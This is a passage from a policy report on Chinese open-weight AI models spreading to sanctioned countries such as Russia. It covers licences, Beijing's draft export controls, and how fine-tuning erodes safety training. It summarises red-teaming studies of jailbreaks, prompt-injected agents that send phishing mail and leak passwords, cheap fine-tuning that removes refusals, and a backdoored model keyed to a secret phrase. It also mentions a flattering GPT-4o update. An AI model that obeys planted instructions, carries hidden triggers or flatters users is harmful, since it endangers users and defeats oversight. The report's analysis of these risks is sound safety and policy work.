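Low prices in China probably also encourage companies to publish their models. DeepSeek-V2 set off a price war in May 2024, in which Alibaba cut the price of one Qwen model by 97 percent. A company that can charge very little for access gives up little revenue by publishing. Many Chinese public bodies also want to run models on their own machines. At least 72 local governments had installed localised versions of DeepSeek by March 2025, according to a report cited by Meinhardt and colleagues. But Baidu sold into the same market and kept its models closed for years, so weak demand for paid access did not force companies to publish.

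The Chinese state promoted open source in its 2017 AI plan, long before the chip controls. A more recent policy suggests that universities count open-source contributions when they evaluate academics, and China's diplomats present shared models as a fairer alternative to American restrictions. But DeepSeek, the most famous Chinese developer of open models, seems to have had little or no direct government support before its V3 model made it well known. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder to a government symposium only after that.

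The chip controls probably pushed Chinese laboratories towards efficient designs and gave some of them an extra reason to publish their models. The controls did not start this practice, and lifting them might not end it. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter controls strengthen China's incentives to develop AI. Even if that is right, stronger incentives to develop AI would not necessarily lead Chinese companies to give their models away.

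### The main model families

Four model families matter most to users in excluded countries. The parameter counts and licences below are for the 2025 versions. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names the newer versions.

| Family | Developer | 2025 version | Parameters: total / used per token | Licence of that version | Newer version, September 2026 |
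|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba | Qwen3 | 0.6 to 235 billion / 22 billion in the largest | Apache 2.0 | Qwen3.8 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | R1 | 671 billion / 37 billion | MIT | V4.1-Flash |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | K2 | 1 trillion / 32 billion | Modified MIT | K3 |
| GLM | Z.ai | GLM-4.5 | 355 billion / 32 billion | MIT | GLM-5.3 |

Qwen has the widest range of sizes, and Alibaba claims it supports 119 languages, which makes it a natural base for local adaptation. DeepSeek became known for mathematics and step-by-step reasoning, and Kimi for programming and using software tools, while GLM is more general-purpose.

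The MIT and Apache licences let anyone use, change and redistribute a model, and neither excludes any country. Chinese developers moved towards such terms during 2025. Before that, Alibaba had limited some versions of Qwen2.5 to research, and DeepSeek had restricted large-scale commercial use of V3. Moonshot has since reintroduced some restrictions. Its K2 licence requires attribution from products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, and its K3 licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. The K3 clause could apply to a large Russian cloud company that rents out the model, but not to a ministry that runs it for its own staff. Moonshot would also struggle to enforce the clause in Russia or Iran.

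Downloads are only a rough guide to use, but they show how widely Chinese models have spread. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads on Hugging Face and American developers for 15.8 percent. The lead was much wider among modified models, with 63 percent of those new to the site in September 2025 built on Chinese models. A Chinese ministry official put total downloads above 10 billion, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). That total must be based on a much broader count, since neither Qwen nor DeepSeek had passed 400 million downloads on Hugging Face by October 2025. None of these figures show how many copies went to Belarus or Iran.

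Estimates of how far Chinese models trail also vary with what is measured. Britain's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks in July 2026, and in the same month independent evaluators ranked Kimi K3 behind only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to AKE's *China* (2026). Yet Cheung and Wang report that leading Chinese founders consider the country roughly two years behind. The founders may have been thinking of computing power, or assuming that American laboratories have better models than the ones they sell. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since July, so K3's ranking that month overstates its current position. For models that the public can use, the best estimate for December 2026 is a gap of some months.

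### Chinese rules at home, and weights abroad

China regulates chatbots more closely than the United States does, but its rules apply to services. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", use lawfully obtained training data, and remove and report illegal content. If a service could sway public opinion, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator.

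A 2024 technical standard turned some of this into tests. A provider must keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those used in testing. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a second set of questions that it should answer. The material to refuse includes a lot of political content, so a high score doesn't mean that a model will refuse to write malware.

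The measures expressly exclude companies and institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Cuban hospital that runs Qwen on its own server therefore has no obligations to Chinese regulators, and Alibaba has no service there to filter or report on. But anything Alibaba trained into the weights to satisfy the rules, including political censorship, remains in the hospital's copy.

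DeepSeek's own testing suggests that R1 is less safe when downloaded than when used through the company's hosted service. In a peer-reviewed article in *Nature* in 2025, DeepSeek rated the safety of the model alone as moderate, comparable to an OpenAI model from May 2024. It gave a much better rating to R1 combined with the hosted service's separate risk-control system, which downloaded copies don't include.

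The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found larger weaknesses. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). In one test, CAISI sent openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get round a model's refusals. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models.

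CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. It planted malicious instructions meant to divert the agents from what their users had asked for. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow these instructions. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. The jailbreaking result concerns misuse by users, but hijacking can harm honest users too. An office worker in Minsk who asks an agent to sort email could have a password stolen through an instruction hidden in one of the messages.

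CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls, so it has an institutional interest in the comparison. Its 94 percent figure counts responses, not all of which were competent help, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. But bias is unlikely to account for a gap between 94 and 8 percent, and anyone with the weights can repeat the test, which R1-0528 failed unmodified.

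### Could the supply stop?

Beijing could end the open releases, and in 2026 it began to consider limits. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, possibly by barring public release. Nine days after Reuters revealed those talks, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". He also called for laws and monitoring to keep AI secure.

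On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published draft export controls covering 23 AI technologies. The draft bans some exports outright, such as technology for generating malicious code, and requires a licence for others. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which quotes the Chinese text, reports that a large model would need a licence if it met any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
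- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The first figure matches the threshold in the Biden administration's abandoned rule on model weights, which exempted any weights a developer published. The Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public but not new open releases, though these can receive a licence automatically. Kimi K3 is over the size limit, but Moonshot published its weights in July, so they stay outside the controls. A successor of the same size would need a licence. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) names Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as another model above 2 trillion parameters.

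AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft export controls exclude hosted access through APIs, websites and apps, even when the model is restricted. But installing such a model locally abroad can require permission, according to the ministry's explanation in Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Beijing would in effect be favouring hosted access, which still lets Chinese companies monitor users and cut them off.

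The releases continue for now. Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October, and ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax soon completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available to download in October. Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November, and there has been no sign of a final version since.

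Analysts disagree about where this leads. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats the draft as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open models. In August, Cheung and Wang had already predicted a tiered system, with basic models released freely, frontier models subject to security review and the most sensitive ones kept inside China. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that observers have forecast a crackdown since R1 appeared and that the releases have continued. A tiered system seems the most likely outcome, because it fits both halves of Xi's speech. An automatic licence places little burden on developers while Beijing approves of open release, and it gives officials an easy way to refuse if they change their minds.

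The companies could also choose to stop releasing open weights. Some Chinese laboratories had begun keeping their newest weights private by April 2026, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, which cites the view that they cannot afford to give away models that are expensive to train. Moonshot's clause on hosting businesses looks like an attempt to recover some of the training costs without closing the model.

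The US government might also interrupt the supply. Sharma reports that the Trump administration was considering trade restrictions on Moonshot and an order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. If the order applied to Hugging Face, downloads of Chinese models there could end. The files would stay available on ModelScope, which Alibaba runs from China, but developers outside China might be slower to find and improve them.

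If Chinese labs stopped publishing weights, excluded countries could go on running, copying and fine-tuning the models already downloaded there, such as Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, indefinitely. As Sharma argues, they depend on the labs for the next release. A model six months behind the frontier today would be about eighteen months behind after a year without a successor, and its users would have to find and fix its security flaws themselves. They could fall back on open models from Mistral or OpenAI, but in December 2025 those two companies had only one model each among the 25 best open ones.

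A licensing system would also let Beijing choose which countries get powerful Chinese models. It could refuse a model's public release but permit a private transfer to Russia or Belarus, and Cuba or Syria would then have to request access too. Ordinary users would notice less, since the draft would not restrict DeepSeek's website.

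## What happens to safety training when a downloaded model is modified

Some people fine-tune a downloaded model to remove its refusals, while others weaken the refusals by accident when they adapt the model to their own work. Deliberate removal mostly adds to the risk of misuse. Accidental loss is harder to notice because the people who caused it believe the model still has its original safeguards.

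### Why refusals are easy to lose

A model picks up most of its knowledge in pre-training, when it processes trillions of tokens of text. Safety training comes later and uses far less data. It leaves most of that knowledge in the weights, so a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may well still contain the answer.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and that behaviour later in the answer stays close to what it was before. A language model writes one token at a time, and each depends on those before it, so a model that opens with an apology normally goes on to refuse. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation. Even before safety training, a model continues an answer in keeping with how it began, so the training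 makes only tiny corrections to the later tokens.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists two further explanations from recent research. Refusals seem to depend on a small share of the parameters, and a model tends to return towards its earlier behaviour when training resumes because pre-training is so much larger than safety training. If any of these explanations is right, new training on any subject can weaken refusals. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), which reviews much of the same evidence, treats deeper safety training as an unsolved problem.

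### Why the developer cannot repair a downloaded copy

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version on its own servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that people were downloading more than three million times a month. If OpenAI found a similar fault in gpt-oss, it could publish a corrected version, but it could not replace the copies on other people's machines.

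Derivative models make repair even harder, because a fix to Qwen does not carry over to models that other developers have already built from it unless each developer rebuilds from the corrected weights.

### Deliberate removal

In the best-known demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues wrote 330 requests that the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the researchers counted the share that received the worst rating. They then fine-tuned two models on ten harmful examples and ran the test again.

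Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI let customers train, cost less than $0.20 and raised its share of harmful answers from 1.8 to 88.8 percent. For a small version of Meta's open-weight Llama-2, the share rose from 0.3 to 50 percent after training on ten examples and to about 80 percent after fifty. None of the test requests were in the training examples, so the models had become generally compliant and were not just repeating what they had seen.

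Newer models have proved similarly fragile. *RefusalGuard* (2026) repeated the ten-example experiment on Google's Gemma-2 and Alibaba's Qwen models. The smallest Gemma model then refused fewer than 30 percent of harmful requests, and the refusal rate of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model collapsed similarly.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For each model, it searched for the modification that most damaged the safeguards while lowering the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. It then scored the modified model's answers from 0 to 1 by how fully they complied and how specific and convincing they were. Every model scored above 0.74 after its most damaging modification.

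When the researchers dropped the limit on lost ability, the general score of one Qwen model fell from 59 to 18 percent. A model that complies with every request but has lost most of its ability is not much help to an attacker, yet studies that count only refusals can make it look dangerous. Hossain and colleagues show that an attacker can usually remove refusals without such a loss.

They also ran smaller experiments on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, which were about as easy to modify as smaller related models. These results give no evidence that safety training is harder to undo in larger models. For a model the size of DeepSeek R1, the main obstacle would probably be finding enough hardware to train it.

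Most people who want a model without refusals can download one that someone else has already modified, without doing any training themselves. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable the safeguards.

Modified copies can also carry hidden faults. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 that gave harmful answers to only 4.2 percent of their test requests. When they added a secret phrase to the same requests, it gave harmful answers to 63.3 percent. A ministry that uses a model modified by a stranger therefore can't rely on a standard safety test to rule out sabotage.

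### Accidental loss, and what a new language does

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the same two models on a widely used collection of ordinary instructions, with no harmful purpose. The share of harmful answers rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama-2. Safeguards against malware and fraud weakened more than most, in both models and with every ordinary dataset the researchers tried.

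Accidental loss of safety training is usually milder than deliberate removal. In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 0.85 on the harmfulness scale after malicious training and 0.35 after harmless training, even when the harmless training used the most damaging settings they could find.

Adapting a model to a local language is one of the most likely reasons for developers in excluded countries to fine-tune it, and Russian developers have built national models on Chinese weights. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, cites a 2025 experiment by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which training a model on a new language weakened its safeguards even though the data was harmless. Two later studies measured the effect in more detail.

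Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, wrote 1,000 everyday questions and answers in English and translated them into eight other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Hindi and Portuguese. They fine-tuned six small models separately on each language. They then sent every model 440 harmful requests, once in English and once in the language of its new training data. The table shows how much the rate of compliance changed for five of the six models.

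| Model | Tested in English | Tested in the language of the new data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 1 billion parameters | Rose sharply for every language except Irish | The same |
| Gemma-3, 4 billion | Hardly moved after English training; mostly fell after the others | Rose sharply, and fourfold for Portuguese |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | Rose for every language | Mixed |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | Rose for every language | Rose for four languages, including Spanish |
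| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Fell for every language except Chinese | The same |

The clearest example of the practical problem is the larger Gemma model, which complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after being adapted to that language as it had before. Someone who ran only an English safety test would probably have concluded that it had become safer. Tests of general ability would not have revealed the problem either, because changes in safety had no consistent relation to changes in ability. The improvement in the smallest Qwen model is doubtful because it also complied with fewer harmless requests after training, so it may simply have become worse at answering anything.

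Hawkins and colleagues translated the non-English answers back into English and had another model judge them. Automatic judges can be wrong, especially about fine-tuned models. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) examined how wrong in *Lost in Refusal*. They fine-tuned a multilingual model of 3.35 billion parameters on 600 harmless instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese. Their automatic judge flagged 5.2 percent of the model's Korean answers to harmful requests before fine-tuning and 17.9 percent afterwards. It detected no change in English.

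Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read a sample of the answers without knowing which version of the model had written them. All three found a rise, but only about 40 to 75 percent as large as the judge's. The judge had also begun to flag more of the model's Korean answers to harmless questions, so its results partly reflected a change in how the model wrote. The damage is real, but published figures that rely only on automatic judges are probably too high.

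When Nikkumbh and colleagues repeated the training without Korean data, the Korean figure rose just as much. The rises in Thai, Javanese and Vietnamese, which were never in the training data, were not clearly smaller than the rise in Korean. A Russian company that adapts a model using Russian and English text could therefore weaken the model's refusals in Persian or Belarusian, languages the company would have little reason to test.

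Developers who don't intend to weaken a model's safety training can partly preserve it. Nikkumbh and colleagues mixed a few dozen of the original model's refusals into the new training data, with five copies of each. This removed more of the Korean rise than a more elaborate method, which had cut it from 12.7 percentage points to 4.4. However, the model then refused more harmless requests. *BYOL* (2026), a project that adapts models to languages with little available text, combined the adapted weights with the original ones. This preserved some of the model's safe behaviour in English but, according to the paper, is unlikely to guarantee safety in other languages. Both methods require few resources, but developers must first know that the model needs repair.

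Neither language study covered Russian, Persian or Belarusian. Korean and Spanish are the closest they come to covering an excluded country other than China. The largest model in either study has 4 billion parameters, a size that suits a laptop or a small office, and the results may not carry over to a national model many times larger.

These studies also provide little evidence about accident risk, because they count answers to harmful requests, not mistakes in answers to legitimate ones. One worrying sign is that the training by Nikkumbh and colleagues lowered the quality of the model's answers to ordinary instructions from 6.32 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale, so adaptation can make a model slightly worse at the work it was meant to improve.

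### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers usually test only the model they are about to publish, but before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI also tested what others could turn it into. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with skilled staff and several million dollars' worth of computing time, who could modify gpt-oss but could not build a similar model from scratch. They then modified the model as that attacker might, using OpenAI's own training methods.

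The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general science questions. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and hacking. They compared the results in both fields with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models, and the biology results also with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and a version of Qwen3.

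In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and trailed it on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On separate tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it roughly matched o3 and scored three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528. Even before the modification, another open-weight model had scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests.

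The hacking results were weaker. Training made little difference to the model's performance on puzzles from professional hacking competitions, and o3 matched or beat it throughout. In simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Most failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools, and training on hacking did not fix these problems.

OpenAI rates a model's biology capability as "High" if the model can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after this training. OpenAI then published the weights.

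The safeguards failed completely in the study, and OpenAI based its case for release on what the model could not do without them. The tests also only approximated real attacks, and the hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Wallace and colleagues did not modify the Chinese models in the same way, so the worst that someone could do with Kimi K2 or DeepSeek R1 remained unmeasured, though it was presumably worse than their published scores suggest.

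The reassurance was also weaker by July 2026, when o3 was more than a year old and the best open models trailed the frontier on cyber tasks by only months. Wallace and colleagues had warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could together take open models past the High threshold.

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release. For people in excluded countries, who mostly download Chinese models, this lack of reported testing matters more than any weakness in OpenAI's study.

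### Defences built in before release

A developer has to build any protections into a model's weights before publishing them. Some researchers have tried to train models to keep their refusals after later tampering. Casper and colleagues note that inventors of such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, even the best fail after several hundred training steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights, usually based on a small batch of examples).

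Hossain and colleagues tested seven of these defences on three models, and none withstood the full range of attacks. Four left the two ready-to-use chat models almost exactly as vulnerable as before. Two others left the Llama models barely able to answer general questions, and attackers could still get harmful answers out of them. The defences worked better against an attacker limited to 64 steps and data that was only 2 percent harmful. In that setting, one carefully adjusted defence cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might protect against careless fine-tuning but do little against a determined attacker.

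Another approach is to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon, then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The stricter of their two filters removed 8 to 9 percent of all documents. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

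O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, which took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. They were more than ten times as resistant as the earlier defences in the comparison. Harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the knowledge either, which makes filtering an attractive way to keep safeguards from being lost by accident.

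A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies the relevant documents with the question. An additional defence prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both supplied documents and trained the model further. Seventeen hours on two chips is also a modest obstacle for a state. Casper and colleagues point out that even attacks of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars, and that nobody knows whether collecting the necessary data would slow an attacker down much.

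The effectiveness of filtering also depends on how thorough it is. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. Removing half the material on a subject may leave plenty to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues removed too much, including many harmless documents.

Casper and colleagues think filtering is suited to removing whole fields of technical knowledge but does little about general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply. Filtering out hacking knowledge is awkward because what helps an attacker break into a network also helps its owner defend it. This limits what filtering can do about the state hackers who worry American officials most.

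### Casual users, and hosted models that allow fine-tuning

Safety training in a published model still has some value. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, assumes that sophisticated attackers will strip the safeguards, but argues that these can still deter opportunistic users. For example, someone might ask an unmodified model for help with a scam and give up when it refuses. The thousands of ready-made models without refusals weaken this argument, since finding one takes much less skill than making one.

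The deterrent is stronger on a domestic cloud because customers who only send requests to a Russian or Iranian company's servers cannot alter the weights. They are stuck with whatever safeguards the operator has left in place.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, makes a different objection to singling out open weights, which is that fine-tuning can strip the safeguards from any model that its provider lets customers train, including hosted ones. The 2023 experiment supports this, because the hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo ended up more compliant than Llama-2 after the same ten examples, even though OpenAI screened uploaded training data. Gomes also points out that under European rules, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's obligations only if the modification is significant, and removing refusals takes too little computation to qualify.

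Fine-tuning can weaken safety training in both hosted and downloaded models, but the provider of a hosted model has more ways to respond. It can add its own safety examples to every customer's training data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 such examples with 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers fell from 91.8 to 23 percent, still far above the 1.8 percent measured before fine-tuning. The provider can also test the finished model before the customer uses it. A domestic cloud that offers fine-tuning could take the same precautions if its owners wanted to.

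## Russia: national models built on Chinese weights

Russian companies download Chinese models and train them further in Russian, as the language experiments did with small models, but on a commercial scale. They then offer the results under Russian names. A bank, a mobile phone operator and the country's largest search company have all done this. The main exception is Sber, the state-controlled bank formerly called Sberbank, which trained its GigaChat models from scratch.

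### Where the main models come from

| Model | Company | Starting weights | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice AI LLM | Yandex (search) | Qwen3-235B | Yandex's documentation |
| T-Pro 2.0 | T-Bank | Qwen3-32B | T-Bank's technical report |
| Cotype | MTS (mobile phones) | Qwen-2.5-32B | Tests by a newspaper |
| BerryLM | Wildberries (online retail) | A Qwen model | Tests by a newspaper |
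| GigaChat | Sber | None | Sber's technical paper |

Yandex has been fairly open about building on Alibaba's Qwen models. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) quotes documentation in which the company says it started Alice AI LLM from the weights of Qwen3-235B. The same passage mentions a training run that started from Qwen-2.5-32B-base, evidently for an earlier model. Some of Yandex's models, however, were not built on Chinese weights. Engineers at T-Bank, which competes with Yandex, describe the small YandexGPT-5-Lite as trained entirely by Yandex.

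The evidence on Cotype and BerryLM is weaker. It comes from tests by Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian newspaper in exile, and the summary in bne IntelliNews does not explain how the tests worked. Sber's developers had already complained in *GigaChat Family* (2025) that neither MTS nor Yandex was open about its training methods.

In its own paper, Sber describes training an open-weight GigaChat model with 20 billion parameters from scratch on 9.5 trillion tokens. This contradicts reports, cited in the Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*, that Sber, like Yandex, took Chinese models and gave them extra training. Sber did borrow from DeepSeek's design. Its paper credits DeepSeek's published work on mixture of experts, and according to Novaya Gazeta Europe, the developers called GigaChat "inspired" by DeepSeek V3.

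The newest version has 432 billion parameters and uses 28 billion of them on each token, according to Sber's page for *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*. It keeps a memory-saving technique from DeepSeek and adds components of Sber's own. Sber has also published checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), which give outsiders some way to check its account.

GigaChat did not inherit DeepSeek's refusals or weaknesses because Sber used DeepSeek's design but not its weights. Alice AI and T-Pro were built on Qwen's weights, so they started with whatever behavior Alibaba had trained into Qwen.

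### From Qwen3-32B to T-Pro 2.0

T-Bank, formerly Tinkoff, has documented its conversion of a Chinese model in unusual detail. In *T-pro 2.0* (2025), its Gen-T team describes starting from Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba had trained on about 36 trillion tokens. The public version of Qwen3-32B is a finished chat model, so it already had Alibaba's safety training. Yandex, by contrast, started from Qwen-2.5-32B-base, which had not gone through that training, so Yandex had to add any reliable refusals itself.

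T-Bank first changed the model's vocabulary, its fixed list of tokens. Qwen's list has relatively few Russian entries, so the model breaks Russian words into many pieces, which makes it slower and more expensive to run in Russian. The team replaced 34,000 rarely used tokens from other scripts with Cyrillic ones. The average number of tokens per word in Russian Wikipedia fell from 3.12 to 2.38. The change also helped with Belarusian, where the average fell from 3.97 to 2.94.

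The model had to learn what the new tokens meant. Qwen had learned to refuse dangerous requests written in the old tokens, and those refusals may not have fully carried over to the new ones.

In the next and largest stage, the team trained the model on 40 billion tokens of instructions and answers. Of these tokens, 49 percent were Russian and 36 percent English, and most of the rest were code and translated pairs. A much larger Alibaba model, Qwen3-235B, rewrote the answers to make them good and consistent.

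Qwen's original safety behaviour was most likely to change during this stage, which took about 9,750 training steps, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. But Qwen3-235B has its own safety training, so if the data included a request for help with a weapon, the larger model would probably have refused, and T-Pro would have learned to copy the refusal. Which effect was stronger depends on how many such requests the data contained. The team's breakdown of the data lists categories such as reasoning, mathematics and real conversations, but not safety.

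T-Bank then trained T-Pro on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. The team filtered 14 million instructions, mostly in English, down to 468,000 and translated those into Russian. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 generated eight candidate answers to each, and a reward model, a separate model trained to score answers, selected the best one. The team used another 30,000 examples to train step-by-step reasoning. T-Pro was therefore built on the weights of one Chinese model and trained on answers from two others.

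Developers usually call the last stage alignment. The team took 100,000 of these instructions and had T-Pro write 16 answers to each. The reward model chose the best and the worst, and further training made T-Pro more likely to write answers like the best one. Whether this strengthens refusals depends on how the reward model scores them. If it scores a helpful answer to a dangerous question above a polite refusal, this stage makes T-Pro less likely to refuse such questions.

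T-Bank tested the reward model's judgement on safety with a Russian translation of a standard benchmark, where it scored 0.89, second among the five reward models compared. That is mildly reassuring about the training, but it doesn't show how T-Pro itself responds when someone asks for malware. The team tested the finished model on knowledge, conversation, mathematics, science and programming, but not on whether it refuses harmful requests. The team mentions "toxicity and safety filtering" in the later stages of training and warns that the model could produce harmful content without safeguards.

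The team could easily have sent a few hundred harmful requests in Russian to both T-Pro and Qwen3-32B to see whether the conversion had weakened the refusals. It built a public website where visitors could put the same question to both models and see the answers side by side, with no additional filter on either. It used the site to demonstrate T-Pro's speed and its Russian.

The conversion succeeded on the measures that T-Bank did use. T-Pro scored 0.66 on MERA, a broad Russian benchmark, compared with 0.582 for Qwen3-32B. It did slightly worse than Qwen in English, scoring 0.765 rather than 0.808 on one set of competition mathematics problems. The team did no work on the model's use of software tools. It expects T-Pro to be about as good as Qwen at such tasks or slightly worse, and any loss of ability there would add to the risk of accidents.

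T-Bank released T-Pro's weights on Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can download the model and modify it again. A developer who does so starts from a model that at least two companies have trained, and only the first had control over the original safeguards.

Sber has published slightly more about safety. GigaChat 2 MAX, its best hosted model in early 2025, scored 0.948 on the harmlessness section of a Russian benchmark, matching the human score. The open-weight GigaChat models scored 0.759 and 0.793. The test measures whether a model can recognise harmless behaviour, which is easier than behaving that way under pressure. It also appears to have only 58 questions, since every published score matches a whole number of correct answers out of 58. The tables published with GigaChat 3.5 Ultra include no safety benchmark.

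### Why companies start from someone else's weights

T-Bank ran its last two stages of training in 37 hours on 32 Nvidia H100 chips. The United States has barred the export of such chips to Russia since 2022, but a company that needs only a few dozen can still find them. Training a large model from scratch takes thousands, and Russian buyers now find it very hard to get that many.

Russia's imports of graphics processors and other AI-related chips were 84 percent lower in 2024 than before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad. Here's what it's really selling*. That figure leaves out some shipments through third countries, but the grey market seems to have shrunk too. Novaya Gazeta Europe reported that unofficial imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026.

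Russia cannot yet rely on domestically produced chips. Before the war, the Russian companies MCST and Baikal Electronics designed processors and had them made in Taiwan. Taiwan's leading chipmaker, TSMC, suspended deliveries after the invasion, leaving more than 300,000 finished or partly finished Baikal processors stuck in Taiwan. The Russia Program reports that Chinese factories have refused the work for fear of American sanctions. Baikal's first AI chips are due around 2029 or 2030. In May 2026, Sber said it was looking for Chinese chips to run GigaChat, but Chinese manufacturers serve their domestic customers first.

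Russian AI developers are also short of money and electricity. bne IntelliNews puts the combined AI hardware budget of all Russian companies at $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion. Four American companies planned to invest at least $635 billion in 2026, although not all of that was for AI. Around Moscow, where most Russian AI developers work, utilities have been refusing to connect new data centres.

These shortages make starting from a free model very attractive. T-Bank claims that building on existing models saves up to 90 percent of the cost of training from scratch, and Yandex says that starting from Qwen3-235B cut its training time by an order of magnitude. Both companies have an interest in defending their choice, but the claims are easy to believe, since T-Pro's main training stage used about a thousandth as many tokens as Alibaba used to train Qwen3-32B. If anything, 90 percent looks low,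 perhaps because it includes staff, data and failed experiments, whose costs don't fall in proportion to the number of tokens.

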